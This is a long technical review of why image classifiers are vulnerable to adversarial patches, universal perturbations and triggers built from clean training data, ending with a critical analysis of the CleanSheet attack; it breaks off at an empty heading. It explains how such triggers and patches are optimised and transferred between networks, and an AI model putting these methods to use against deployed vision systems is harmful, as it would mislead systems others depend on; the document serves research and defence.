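A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, some much harder to attack than others. For one type of data, there are proofs that gradient descent ends up with a network that is easy to attack.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the data form k clusters in d dimensions. One cluster might contain side views of elephants and another front views. Each cluster has a centre μ⁽ʲ⁾ of length √d and a label y⁽ʲ⁾ of +1 or −1, and the centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. The network N has two layers. Each neuron in its hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative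 values with zero.

They first show that a robust network exists. It has one neuron per cluster, and each neuron stays off unless the input comes from its cluster. An attacker must move the input a distance of more than √d/8 to flip the network's output, which is within a constant factor of the best any classifier could do.

Training leads elsewhere. Frei and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems established that once gradient flow has a low enough loss, the direction of its weights θ approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

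minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

In words, training tends towards small weights that still classify every example with some room to spare. Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the training data, every network satisfying those conditions is accurate on new examples but has a shared weakness. There is a single vector

z = a · Σⱼ y⁽ʲ⁾ μ⁽ʲ⁾, with a > 0 and ‖z‖ ≤ O( √( d / (c²k) ) )

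such that, for a fresh example x with label y,

Pr[ sign N(x − y·z) ≠ sign N(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Here c is a lower bound on each label's share of the clusters, and ε can be made small. Adding z to negative examples makes the network classify nearly all of them as positive, and subtracting it from positive examples has the reverse effect. As k grows, z becomes much shorter than the changes of order √d that the robust network can withstand.

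Since z depends only on the cluster centres, it is the same for every input and for every network that training could converge to. It is therefore a universal perturbation that also transfers between networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) earlier proved a similar result for training examples that are almost perpendicular to each other, a condition that limits the number of examples. Frei and colleagues need only the cluster centres to be almost perpendicular.

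Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, show what the neurons learn. They assume exactly perpendicular centres and small initial weights, and train only the first layer. After a finite number of steps, the weights w of every neuron that counts towards the positive class satisfy

w ≈ λ · Σ μⱼ / ‖μⱼ‖², summed over all positive clusters

for some positive number λ. The neurons for the negative class do the same with the negative clusters. No neuron specialises in side-on elephants. Each one responds to a nearly equal mixture of all the positive clusters.

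The mixture is fragile because an attacker can change every part of it at once. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 values. With k = 100 clusters and negligible noise, a side-on elephant activates only one of the 100 directions, but the averaging network also responds to small movements along the other 99. Spreading the change over all of them changes the network's answer with a total movement of length √(d/k), or about 5.5. The network with one neuron per cluster does not respond to small movements towards other clusters, so the attacker has to move the picture halfway to a cluster with the opposite label, a distance of about 39.

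In this example, each cluster centre is a robust feature, but the average of the centres is a useful, non-robust feature. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks similarly combine many meaningful and fairly robust features into one non-robust feature.

Li and colleagues also proved that finer labels fix the problem in their setting. If the network must name the cluster and not just the class, each neuron aligns with one centre and the network withstands changes on the scale of √d. Experiments on real pictures showed a similar effect. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes were split into two groups of five, a network trained with all ten labels resisted attacks on the two-group task better than one trained with only two labels. But fine labels don't fully solve the problem, since the VGG16 network that Tao and colleagues misled with a 22-pixel patch had learned 1,000 classes.

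These theorems describe a much simpler setting than a modern image classifier. They cover two-layer networks with two labels and assume that the clusters are almost unrelated, whereas photographs of elephants and buses share skies, roads and lighting. Li and colleagues require the number of dimensions, d, to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, this suggests billions of dimensions, although their own simulation shows the averaging with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. The theorems also concern changes that are small in ℓ2 length, so they explain universal perturbations better than visible stickers.

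*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that a small change, replacing ReLU with a polynomial version of it, can make the network robust on similar clustered data, because the neurons then tend to align with individual clusters. Fragility therefore depends on the data, the network design and the training algorithm together.

Even when training moves toward a robust solution, it may take too long to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network of two neurons trained on two points, at −1 and +1. The most robust decision boundary is at zero. Gradient descent approaches it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. At that rate, halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps.

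### Backgrounds that override insects

Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on the usual test pictures but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. The network learned where each shape usually appeared in the picture, and did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched.

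The clearest measurement of a shortcut overriding an object comes from image backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One background from an insect photograph worked much like a very large trigger, making a ResNet-50 network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Most insect backgrounds fooled the network far less often. But when an attacker could choose the most misleading background from any class for each object, the network could be made to misclassify 87.5% of the objects.

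Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than a network trained on the originals, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. As with the elephants on tarmac, counterexamples taught the network to rely less on the background.

Newer models still depend on context. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to completely unrelated, and all 35 models became less accurate as the mismatch grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched to the worst-matched backgrounds.

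They then examined ViT-B/16, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines the information from them. In most of the additional errors, few patches showed evidence of the object. In a smaller group, many patches indicated the right object, but the final answer was still wrong. Re-ranking the answers using the patches recovered up to 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, measured on the same pictures used to develop the method. So a misleading background can cause an error either because the network barely detects the object or because it loses evidence of the object when combining the patches.

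Shortcuts can also be textures. Hermann and colleagues repeat the common view that networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes it. Earlier tests used images in which shape and texture conflicted. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time, and found that convolutional networks, the most common older design, depended mostly on local shapes. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

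Some textures appear as frequency patterns, which are repeated changes in brightness at particular spacings. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found strong frequency shortcuts in a ResNet-50 network for classes including zebra, airliner and container ship. Different searches found different sets of frequencies for the same class, but the filtered pictures had similar textures. An attacker looking for a zebra trigger could therefore choose from several versions of much the same pattern.

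### Why different networks learn similar features

A trigger built on one network can work on another because networks learn some of the same shortcuts. Simplicity bias is one reason for this overlap, since a feature that is simple for one network design tends to be simple for others. Shah and colleagues found that three very different designs, trained on the same artificial data, were vulnerable to essentially the same universal perturbation.

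*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that attacks transfer because two networks that have learned the same data well must represent those data in similar ways, even if their weights differ. But networks that agree on ordinary pictures can still disagree on altered ones, as they do on Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fool one network but not others. Frei and colleagues' theorem does guarantee a shared weakness, but only for two-layer networks and clustered data.

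The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that models' internal representations converge as the models improve, even when their designs and training data differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

How similar models appear depends largely on how researchers measure similarity. One method compares which pictures each model places closest to a given picture. Other methods compare how the models arrange the whole set of pictures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that large models get inflated scores. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for this removes most of the apparent growth in overall similarity, but larger models still agree more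 about which pictures are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have hidden the overall trend, so it remains unclear whether overall similarity grows.

When two networks agree on which pictures are similar, an attacker has some reason to expect the same features to mislead both. For example, if both networks place a picture with an elephant's trunk near other pictures of elephants, adding a trunk to a different picture may mislead both. This evidence is indirect, because these studies compare models on ordinary inputs, not on buses with trunks pasted onto them.

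Jalwana and colleagues' argument also implies that networks trained on different pictures, or with a different list of classes, should learn different representations, even of the classes they share. Most published tests of transfer use a surrogate and a target trained on overlapping data, which gives the attacker an advantage that may not exist in practice.

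## How does a helpful feature become a trigger?

A classifier returns one label even when a picture contains strong evidence for two. A trigger can therefore change the label without hiding the object, as long as it provides more evidence for the target class than the object provides for the correct one.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 6.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "elephant". An attacker pastes a small patch near the edge. The patch covers the tip of the cat's tail, which lowers "cat" to 5.7, and adds 6.5 to "elephant", which rises to 7.5. Leaving all other classes aside, the probability of "elephant" is now

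e^7.5 / (e^7.5 + e^5.7) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.8) ≈ 0.86

compared with less than 1% before. The evidence for the cat is almost intact, but the label has changed.

In this example, the patch adds 6.5 to the "elephant" score and takes 0.3 from the "cat" score, a total shift of 6.8, which is enough to close the gap of 5.0 between them. The gap varies from picture to picture. Suppose the gap between the winning class and "elephant" is normally distributed across all pictures, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A trigger that shifts the scores by 8 closes every gap up to two standard deviations above the mean, so it flips about 98% of pictures. A shift of 6.8 flips 88%, a shift of 5 flips half, and a shift of 3.5 flips only 16%.

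The trigger's effect only needs to exceed most of the gaps, so the attacker can make the trigger without seeing the pictures or matching it to them. This may also explain why transfer can fail so abruptly. If the trigger's effect is 8 on the surrogate but 5 on the target, and the gaps are the same on both, its success rate drops from 98% to 50%.

This calculation assumes that the trigger is worth the same on every picture. If its worth varied independently of the gap, with a standard deviation of 2, the combined standard deviation would be 2.5, and a trigger worth 8 on average would flip 88% of pictures instead of 98%. Experiments are needed to determine how neatly real networks add up evidence.

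### How a small patch can outweigh a large object

Some networks add up evidence by design. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, classifiers that compute logits for each small square of a picture separately and then average them. A BagNet using 33-by-33-pixel squares had the right answer among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. Five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because it ignores whether there is a frame or a saddle.

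Some of its mistakes look like accidental triggers. It classified a cleaver as a "granny smith" apple because of the green edges of some sliced cucumber, and a miniskirt as a "book jacket" because of the lettering in the picture. VGG-16, an ordinary network, misclassified the same pictures.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks also add up evidence by blanking out squares covering a quarter of each picture, first one at a time and then all together. If the evidence adds, the changes in the logit from blanking each square should sum to the change from blanking them all. In VGG-16, parts of a picture more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions, so the additive account fits them less well.

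Averaging ought to protect a network against small patches, since a patch reaches only a few of the locations that go into the average. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain why it often doesn't. Many convolutional networks end with a grid of feature vectors, each a list of numbers describing one region of the picture. The network averages these vectors and multiplies the result by a set of weights for each class. The logit of a class for a patched picture is then

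(1/n) · Σᵢ ( fᵢ · w + f*ᵢ · w ) + b

where n is the number of locations, fᵢ is the vector at location i in the clean picture, f*ᵢ is the change the patch makes to it, w holds the weights of the class and b is a constant. An average has no built-in limit on how much one location can contribute. If the grid has 49 locations and the patch affects 16 of them, adding 6.5 to "elephant" takes an extra 6.5 × 49/16, or about 20, at each affected location.

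Yu and colleagues looked for such concentrated changes in the features of a ResNet-50 network, using patches that covered 5% of each ImageNet picture. In the last layer before averaging, the change at the patch's location was on average 3.39 times as long as a typical clean feature vector. In an early layer the ratio was only 1.05, so the effect builds up as the signal passes through the network. They estimated that the ratio must exceed 2.2 for a patch to change the network's prediction, and it did in 99.2% of the tested pictures. The estimate relies on several simplifying assumptions, including that the weights of the two competing classes are perpendicular, but it fits the measurements well.

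### The toaster sticker

The best-known early demonstration is the adversarial patch, a printable sticker that Brown, Mané and colleagues described in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). The image classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a sticker designed for the class "toaster" beside the banana, the network answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

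They designed the sticker by solving

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here ŷ is the target class, and A pastes the patch p into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E averages over random pictures, locations and transformations. The optimisation therefore favours patterns that work against any background over those that depend on a particular picture. A single patch optimised against four ImageNet networks at once also worked on a fifth that was not used to design it.

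As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which did far worse than the optimised patches of the same size. So the natural feature was a poor trigger in its unaltered form, at least when it was small. Much of a toaster photograph does little to raise the "toaster" logit, whereas an optimiser can fill every pixel with whatever raises it most. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) quotes a passage in which Goodfellow and colleagues call a similar effect in linear models "accidental steganography". Such a model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger.

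Brown and colleagues argue that the network has to learn to find the most salient item in a picture, because a training picture may show several things but has only one correct label. They say the patch works because it is more salient than any real object. This is plausible, but it explains little if "salient" just means "whatever determines the label". The long feature vectors that Yu and colleagues measured give the word some meaning beyond that.

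The patch still has to be fairly large. To fool a network when placed at random locations on random pictures, it must cover a much larger area than is needed to change one picture's label to any wrong answer. The printed sticker also had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the view.

### Can clean pictures act as poison?

Ge and colleagues argue that ordinary training pictures can do the work of poisoned ones. The argument builds on their description of a picture as a list of strengths, with 1 for its own class. A bus photograph, with "bus" listed first and "elephant" second, is

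{ 1, η₁, η₂, … }, labelled "bus"

where every η is below 1. An attacker who poisons the training data adds a trigger of strength δ and changes the label:

{ 1, δ + η₁, η₂, … }, labelled "elephant"

For the trigger to override the bus, δ + η₁ must exceed 1. Since η₁ differs from picture to picture, the simplest solution is to make δ itself greater than 1.

Now take a clean elephant photograph, { η₀, 1, η₂, … }, where η₀ is the slight resemblance to a bus. Taking out the factor η₀ gives

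η₀ · { 1, 1/η₀, η₂/η₀, … }

Because η₀ is below 1, 1/η₀ is above 1, and there is always some δ′ between the two. Writing 1/η₀ as δ′ + η₁′, and η₂/η₀ as η₂′, turns the list into

η₀ · { 1, δ′ + η₁′, η₂′, … }, labelled "elephant"

which has the same form as the poisoned bus. For example, strengths of 0.2 for "bus", 1 for "elephant" and 0.1 for "teapot" become 1, 5 and 0.5. The elephant photograph now looks like a full-strength bus with an elephant trigger worth 4.5 on top of an ordinary elephant strength of 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change which class is strongest, so Ge and colleagues conclude that clean data can in theory serve for a backdoor attack.

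The algebra is right, but it shows only that the rescaling preserves the ranking of the classes, and "elephant" ranking first in an elephant picture was never in dispute. The rescaling changes the probabilities used in training. If the strengths were logits, "elephant" would beat "bus" with a probability of 69% before the rescaling and 98% after it.

A bigger problem is that the elephant photograph contains no bus. A poisoned picture trains the network to answer "elephant" when an entire bus is visible, whereas the rescaled photograph only treats a trace of bus, with a strength of 0.2, as a whole one. Suppose the ears and trunk account for 0.6 of the elephant's strength, and someone pastes them onto a bus picture that already has an elephant strength of 0.1. Even if the two add perfectly, the elephant's total is 0.7, which is less than the bus's 1, so the attack fails. The derivation doesn't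 show that enough of the excess fits into a small patch, or that it would add to the elephant strength already in a different picture.

The argument gives a reason to look for triggers in clean models, but experiments have to show that they exist. Brown and colleagues have shown this with a sticker, and Tao and colleagues with a patch. Ge and colleagues report that the attack's success rate against one ImageNet network rose from 53.82% to 98.56% when the attacker had access to that network.

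### When the picture becomes the noise

An attack success rate shows that a trigger wins, but not how. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, examined the whole list of logits, not just the highest. They fed a network an input a, an input b and their sum c, and recorded the three lists of 1,000 logits, Lₐ, L_b and L_c. Then they calculated the Pearson correlation between L_c and each of the other two:

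r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y)

The correlation between two lists is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The input whose logits correlate more strongly with L_c has more influence on the result.

They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the correlations with the sum were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the label of the photograph with the higher correlation, "wood rabbit". For 445 of 1,000 random pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the one with the higher correlation. The other 555 sums got a label that matched neither photograph.

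These figures also allow a rough test of the additive account. The logits of two unrelated photographs are nearly uncorrelated, so adding the squares of the two correlations gives roughly the share of the variation in L_c that a weighted sum of Lₐ and L_b can explain. From the reported averages and spreads, that share is about 68% for the 445 pairs and 56% for the 555. Addition is a fair approximation that leaves a good deal unexplained, though laying one whole photograph over another is a harder test of it than putting a patch in a corner.

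In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" to a photograph, using the network VGG19. The perturbation changed no pixel value by more than 10 levels out of 255, so a person would see only the photograph. But the logits of the combined image had almost no correlation with those of the photograph, and correlated more strongly with those of the perturbation. When the researchers instead added moderate random noise to the photograph, the correlation between its logits and those of the noisy image stayed at 0.91. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that pictures behave like noise when combined with it.

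By contrast, when a perturbation was made for a single picture, the picture's logits still dominated and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise, yet the label changed. Such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its picture. A trigger can't depend on a particular picture, because it has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen.

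Perturbations optimised on collections of everyday objects and scenes worked nearly as well as those optimised on ImageNet itself. This partly supports the idea that pictures are only noise, which implies that an attacker could use almost any pictures. But plain white pictures and random noise worked less well, so "only noise" is an exaggeration. An attacker seems to need pictures with realistic competing features to optimise a good trigger.

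A feature's dominance can also be specific to one network. A "sea lion" perturbation built on VGG16 made that network classify 82.90% of pictures as "sea lion". The rate was 13.69% on the closely related VGG19 and 0.01% on ResNet152. The perturbation still changed 36.73% of ResNet152's labels, but almost always to other classes.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) found the same dominance inside the network. It measured the entropy of each layer's activity. Entropy is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. Clean and perturbed pictures had similar entropy in early layers, but in deep layers the entropy of perturbed pictures was clearly lower and close to that of the perturbation alone. The pattern was similar in seven networks trained on five datasets.

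The dominant features sometimes look like the target class. Park, Wei and colleagues cut universal perturbations into random squares and tested each square separately (*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, 2021). The most effective squares were those a person could most easily recognise, for example as a bird or a cat's head. The universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down, while perturbations made for one picture fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

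But a pattern that looks like a bird isn't necessarily more informative about birds. Park and colleagues repeated Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment with a random target for each picture, using both single-picture and universal perturbations. A network that learned from single-picture perturbations classified 74.5% of real test pictures correctly, compared with 23.2% for one that learned from universal perturbations and 10% for guessing. The difference may partly be because universal perturbations repeat the same few patterns, which a network can learn without learning much about the class. Even so, a trigger seems to use a narrow part of what the network has learned about its target class.

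### Where simple addition fails

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found patterns for which a class's logit is nearly the sum of two parts, one that depends only on how much of the pattern a picture contains and one that depends on everything else in the picture. Adding mild diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog, and the same stripes worked on most other pictures. The network also used these patterns to classify ordinary pictures, so suppressing them would lower its accuracy. But subtracting the stripes also raised the "frog" logit, whereas in a plain weighted sum it would have lowered it. So even for these patterns, a trigger's effect isn't simply proportional to its strength.

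Evidence can also saturate, so that adding more makes no difference. A patch that adds 6.5 to a logit won't necessarily add 13 if the attacker pastes it twice. The saturation point depends on the network, and it could be much lower than it usually is. Brendel and Bethge replaced the logit of each square in a BagNet with 0 or 1, depending on whether it passed a threshold. A square with overwhelming evidence then counted no more than one that barely passed. With well-chosen thresholds, top-five accuracy was still within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original, so the unlimited contributions that help a trigger add little to that network's accuracy.

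Attention is a more serious complication. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each token then collects information from all the tokens, using weights that depend on similarity scores and always sum to 1. With 197 tokens and equal scores, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. If a patch raises its own token's score by 8, that token gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 196), or 94%, and the rest share 6%. The tokens that show the cat then get much less weight, even though the patch doesn't cover any of the cat.

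Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) designed patches to do this in *Give Me Your Attention*. Patches covering 0.5% of the picture reduced some transformers' ImageNet accuracy to as little as 0%. Ordinary gradient-based attacks mostly miss this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the one through the tokens' content. Training seems to create the weakness. In one transformer, the matrix that produces the first layer's similarity scores could stretch an input by a factor of up to 61 after training, compared with 0.8 before.

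Lovisotto and colleagues computed a separate patch for each picture and counted any wrong answer as a success, so their patches weren't triggers in the full sense. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the same mechanism for patches that push many pictures towards one target class.

Attention also lets small patches stop an object detector from finding other objects in the scene. Lovisotto and colleagues used such patches to reduce the standard accuracy score of DETR, a detector that uses attention, to below 3%. This undermines a prediction by Brown and colleagues, who expected that a detector, which labels each object separately, would call their patch a toaster and label the other objects as usual.

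Context matters even without an optimised patch. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut a real elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a living room. A leading detector of the time missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. The detector also stopped reporting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and relabelled a chair as a couch. How strongly the same image of an elephant counts as evidence for "elephant" evidently depends on where it appears. Pasting also leaves sharp edges that real photographs lack, which may account for some of these errors.

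A patch may also change the prediction by covering the object. If the patch in the first example covered the cat's face, the score for "cat" might fall from 6.0 to 3.5. A patch that added only 3.0 to "elephant" would then be enough, because "elephant" would score 4.0. The same patch would fail in a corner, where it wouldn't cover the face. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the others by moving pasted objects around 29 pictures. By one measure, the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when they excluded positions where it overlapped any of the original objects, so covering explained much of the disturbance, but not all of it.

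## How can a trigger be built from clean training data?

CleanSheet, which Ge and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2024, builds its triggers using surrogate models trained on the same images as the target model. Finding a trigger that misleads the surrogates is fairly easy, so most of the method is devoted to making the trigger work on the target too.

### What the attacker knows

Ge and colleagues assume that the attacker knows part of the target's training data but nothing else about the target, and cannot interfere with its training or send it trial queries.

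The attacker could know the training data if the victim trained on a public collection such as ImageNet, if the victim adapted a public model trained on one, or if the data leaked.

Jalwana and colleagues complain that many supposedly black-box attacks rely on such knowledge without saying so. Ge and colleagues disclose it, but the phrase "part of the training data" understates the attacker's access in the main tests, where the attacker has all the training data for four of the five image collections.

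### A mask and a pattern

A CleanSheet trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which is a picture the same size as the input, and a mask M, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

T(x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original picture x stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two. If a pixel has the value 200, the pattern has 40 there and the mask is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160.

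The paper calls the mask binary, but the method averages several masks, which produces fractional values. The result is often closer to a translucent overlay than to a sticker.

The attacker has two goals that conflict. The network should give the altered picture the target label, and a person should still recognise the original object. CleanSheet combines them into one quantity and searches for the mask and pattern that make it as small as possible:

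average over pictures x of ℓ( f(T(x)), yₜ ) + λ · D(M)

Here f is the network, yₜ is the target class, and ℓ is a loss that is small when the network outputs yₜ. D measures the size of the mask, and λ sets the weight given to that size. Ge and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the success rate on the attacker's own models above 99%. They therefore prioritize misclassification over a small mask and set no limit on how visible the trigger can become.

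The choice of D also affects how noticeable the trigger is and how often it works. An ℓ1 penalty adds up the mask values of all the pixels, while an ℓ∞ penalty counts only the highest one, so it doesn't stop the trigger from spreading across the picture. Ge and colleagues think the ℓ1 and ℓ2 triggers look less conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, however, the ℓ1 triggers succeeded on an average of 77% of pictures, compared with 95% for ℓ2 and 98% for ℓ∞.

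### Why one surrogate isn't enough

To search for a trigger, the attacker must calculate how each pixel affects the loss, which requires a network whose weights the attacker can read. The attacker therefore uses a surrogate network in place of the target. Ge and colleagues found that triggers built this way often misled the surrogate but not the target, even when both networks were trained on the same data.

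They suggest two causes. The surrogate may have overfitted, meaning it memorised details of its training pictures that don't help with new ones. Different networks may also learn different features. The search can't distinguish a pattern that any network would recognise as a trunk from one that only this surrogate would, because both lower the loss equally well.

Any part of the trigger's effect that depends on quirks of the surrogate does not transfer to the target. Losing even part of the effect can make the success rate drop sharply, as in the earlier example of logit gaps.

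### The best model teaches the others

Ge and colleagues use what they call competitive distillation to counter overfitting. The attacker trains four surrogates side by side: two ResNets, a VGG and a MobileNet.

In ordinary training, the label of an elephant picture is just "elephant". In distillation, a student network also learns to match a teacher network's probabilities. If the teacher assigns 90% to "elephant" and 7% to "rhinoceros", the student learns that this elephant looks a little like a rhinoceros. Matching these probabilities also discourages the student from memorising every label with complete confidence.

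The teacher is usually a fully trained network, but CleanSheet chooses one from the surrogates while they are still training. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training pictures, the surrogate with the best accuracy on held-out pictures becomes the teacher. It then learns from the true labels alone, while the other three learn from both the labels and the teacher.

The attacker also builds the trigger while the surrogates are still training. Ge and colleagues support this with attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. By the fifth epoch, the maps already highlighted the object more than the background, although the network was only 64% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% after 150 epochs. A few maps are weak evidence that the remaining epochs don't matter. Ge and colleagues argue more convincingly that a trigger that has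 to keep working while the weights change can't depend too closely on one fixed network.

### Passing the trigger from model to model

The second remedy adapts model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains one network on several tasks so that it learns what they have in common. CleanSheet trains a trigger instead of a network, and each task is to mislead one of the surrogates.

Ge and colleagues adjust the trigger to mislead one surrogate, then adjust the result to mislead the next, and so on through all four. This produces four versions of the pattern and the mask, which they average to get the starting point for the next round.

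Averaging the four versions favors changes that help against every surrogate. If all four brighten a certain pixel by 20 levels, the average does too. If only one does so, because of a quirk of one surrogate, the average brightens it by 5. Over many rounds, the shared changes build up and the others fade.

Ge and colleagues take the part that survives to be the robust features, though the procedure only selects for shared ones.

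### Which remedy matters more

Ge and colleagues tested the attack with and without each remedy. These are the average success rates over four target networks, calculated from their results. In the ImageNet columns, an attack succeeds if the target class is among the network's top five answers.

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
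| Neither remedy | 42% | 57% | 55% | 42% |
| Distillation only | 75% | 73% | 52% | 46% |
| Meta-learning only | 78% | 91% | 64% | 53% |
| Both | 97% | 97% | 78% | 71% |

The two remedies clearly work best together. But according to the paper's text, distillation alone brings a marked improvement and meta-learning alone brings little, while every column of the table shows the reverse. Swapped row labels would explain the mismatch, which also appears in the shorter conference version by Ge, Wang and colleagues, *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Network by Analyzing Training Data*.

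Neither version of the paper specifies whether the attack without remedies used one surrogate or all four. If it used one, some of the improvement may come from using more surrogates.

### Results on five image collections

Ge and colleagues attacked 79 ordinary networks, most of them downloaded ready-made.

| Collection | Classes | Training data the attacker has | Networks attacked | Average success | Lowest |
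|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | all | 18 | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | all | 18 | 97.5% | 89.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | all | 14 | 91.8% | 85.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | all | 14 | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, target in top five | 1,000 | about 10% | 15 | 70.3% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, target ranked first | 1,000 | about 10% | 15 | 43% | 14.8% |

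On the four smaller datasets, CleanSheet works about as well as a planted backdoor. For comparison, Ge and colleagues cite a success rate of 97.29% for an attack that poisons 5% of CIFAR-10's training data. CleanSheet also worked on ShuffleNet and RepVGG, two network families that the surrogates didn't include. However, all 79 targets and all the surrogates were convolutional networks.

On ImageNet, a system that acts on its single best answer would be misled 43% of the time on average, well below the headline figure of 70.3% but far above the 0.1% expected by chance. The rate ranges from 15% for one wide ResNet to 60% for VGG-11.

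Ge and colleagues attribute the lower figure to networks' limited ability to learn ImageNet's features. But as mentioned earlier, the attack almost always succeeded against one ResNet when the attacker had access to it, which suggests that the difficulty was in transferring the attack between networks.

In the ImageNet tests, the attacker had pictures from only the first 100 classes, and the test pictures may all have come from those classes too. If so, the tests don't support Ge and colleagues' conclusion that the trigger works on pictures from all 1,000 classes, including those the attacker has never seen. The doubt comes from the accuracy figures. Ge and colleagues list VGG-16 as 79.2% accurate, whereas *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) lists it as 71.6% accurate on ImageNet. Almost every percentage in the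 ImageNet results is also a multiple of 0.02, which is what a test on 5,000 pictures would produce. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so 100 classes contain exactly 5,000.

A smaller problem is that the 100-class results for DenseNet-201 are identical to those for a VGG network, probably because of a copying error. The paper also prints two different sets of results for fainter triggers, both labelled CIFAR-10. In one, a trigger at a tenth of its full strength "succeeds" on about 10% of pictures, and in the other on about 1%. One set may belong to CIFAR-100. The headline CIFAR-10 figures almost exactly match the second set's results at 90% of full strength, so it's unclear which dataset they describe.

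### Some target classes are much easier than others

Ge and colleagues also built triggers for ten target classes in each CIFAR dataset. On CIFAR-10, these succeeded about 91% of the time on average. On CIFAR-100, the average was about 81%, well below the headline figure of 97.5%, and the averages for individual classes ranged from 64% to 95%. One trigger worked on only 19.7% of pictures against RepVGG-A0, a network that the headline trigger misled 99% of the time.

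Ge and colleagues suggest that some classes, such as airplanes, have more distinctive features that are easier to extract. Hirano and Takemoto found similar differences between classes with universal perturbations. At the same size, a perturbation aimed at "golf ball" worked on 81% of unseen pictures against VGG-16, while one aimed at "broccoli" worked on 60%. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer may therefore succeed less often than one who needs only some wrong answer and can choose an easy class.

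### How much data the attacker needs

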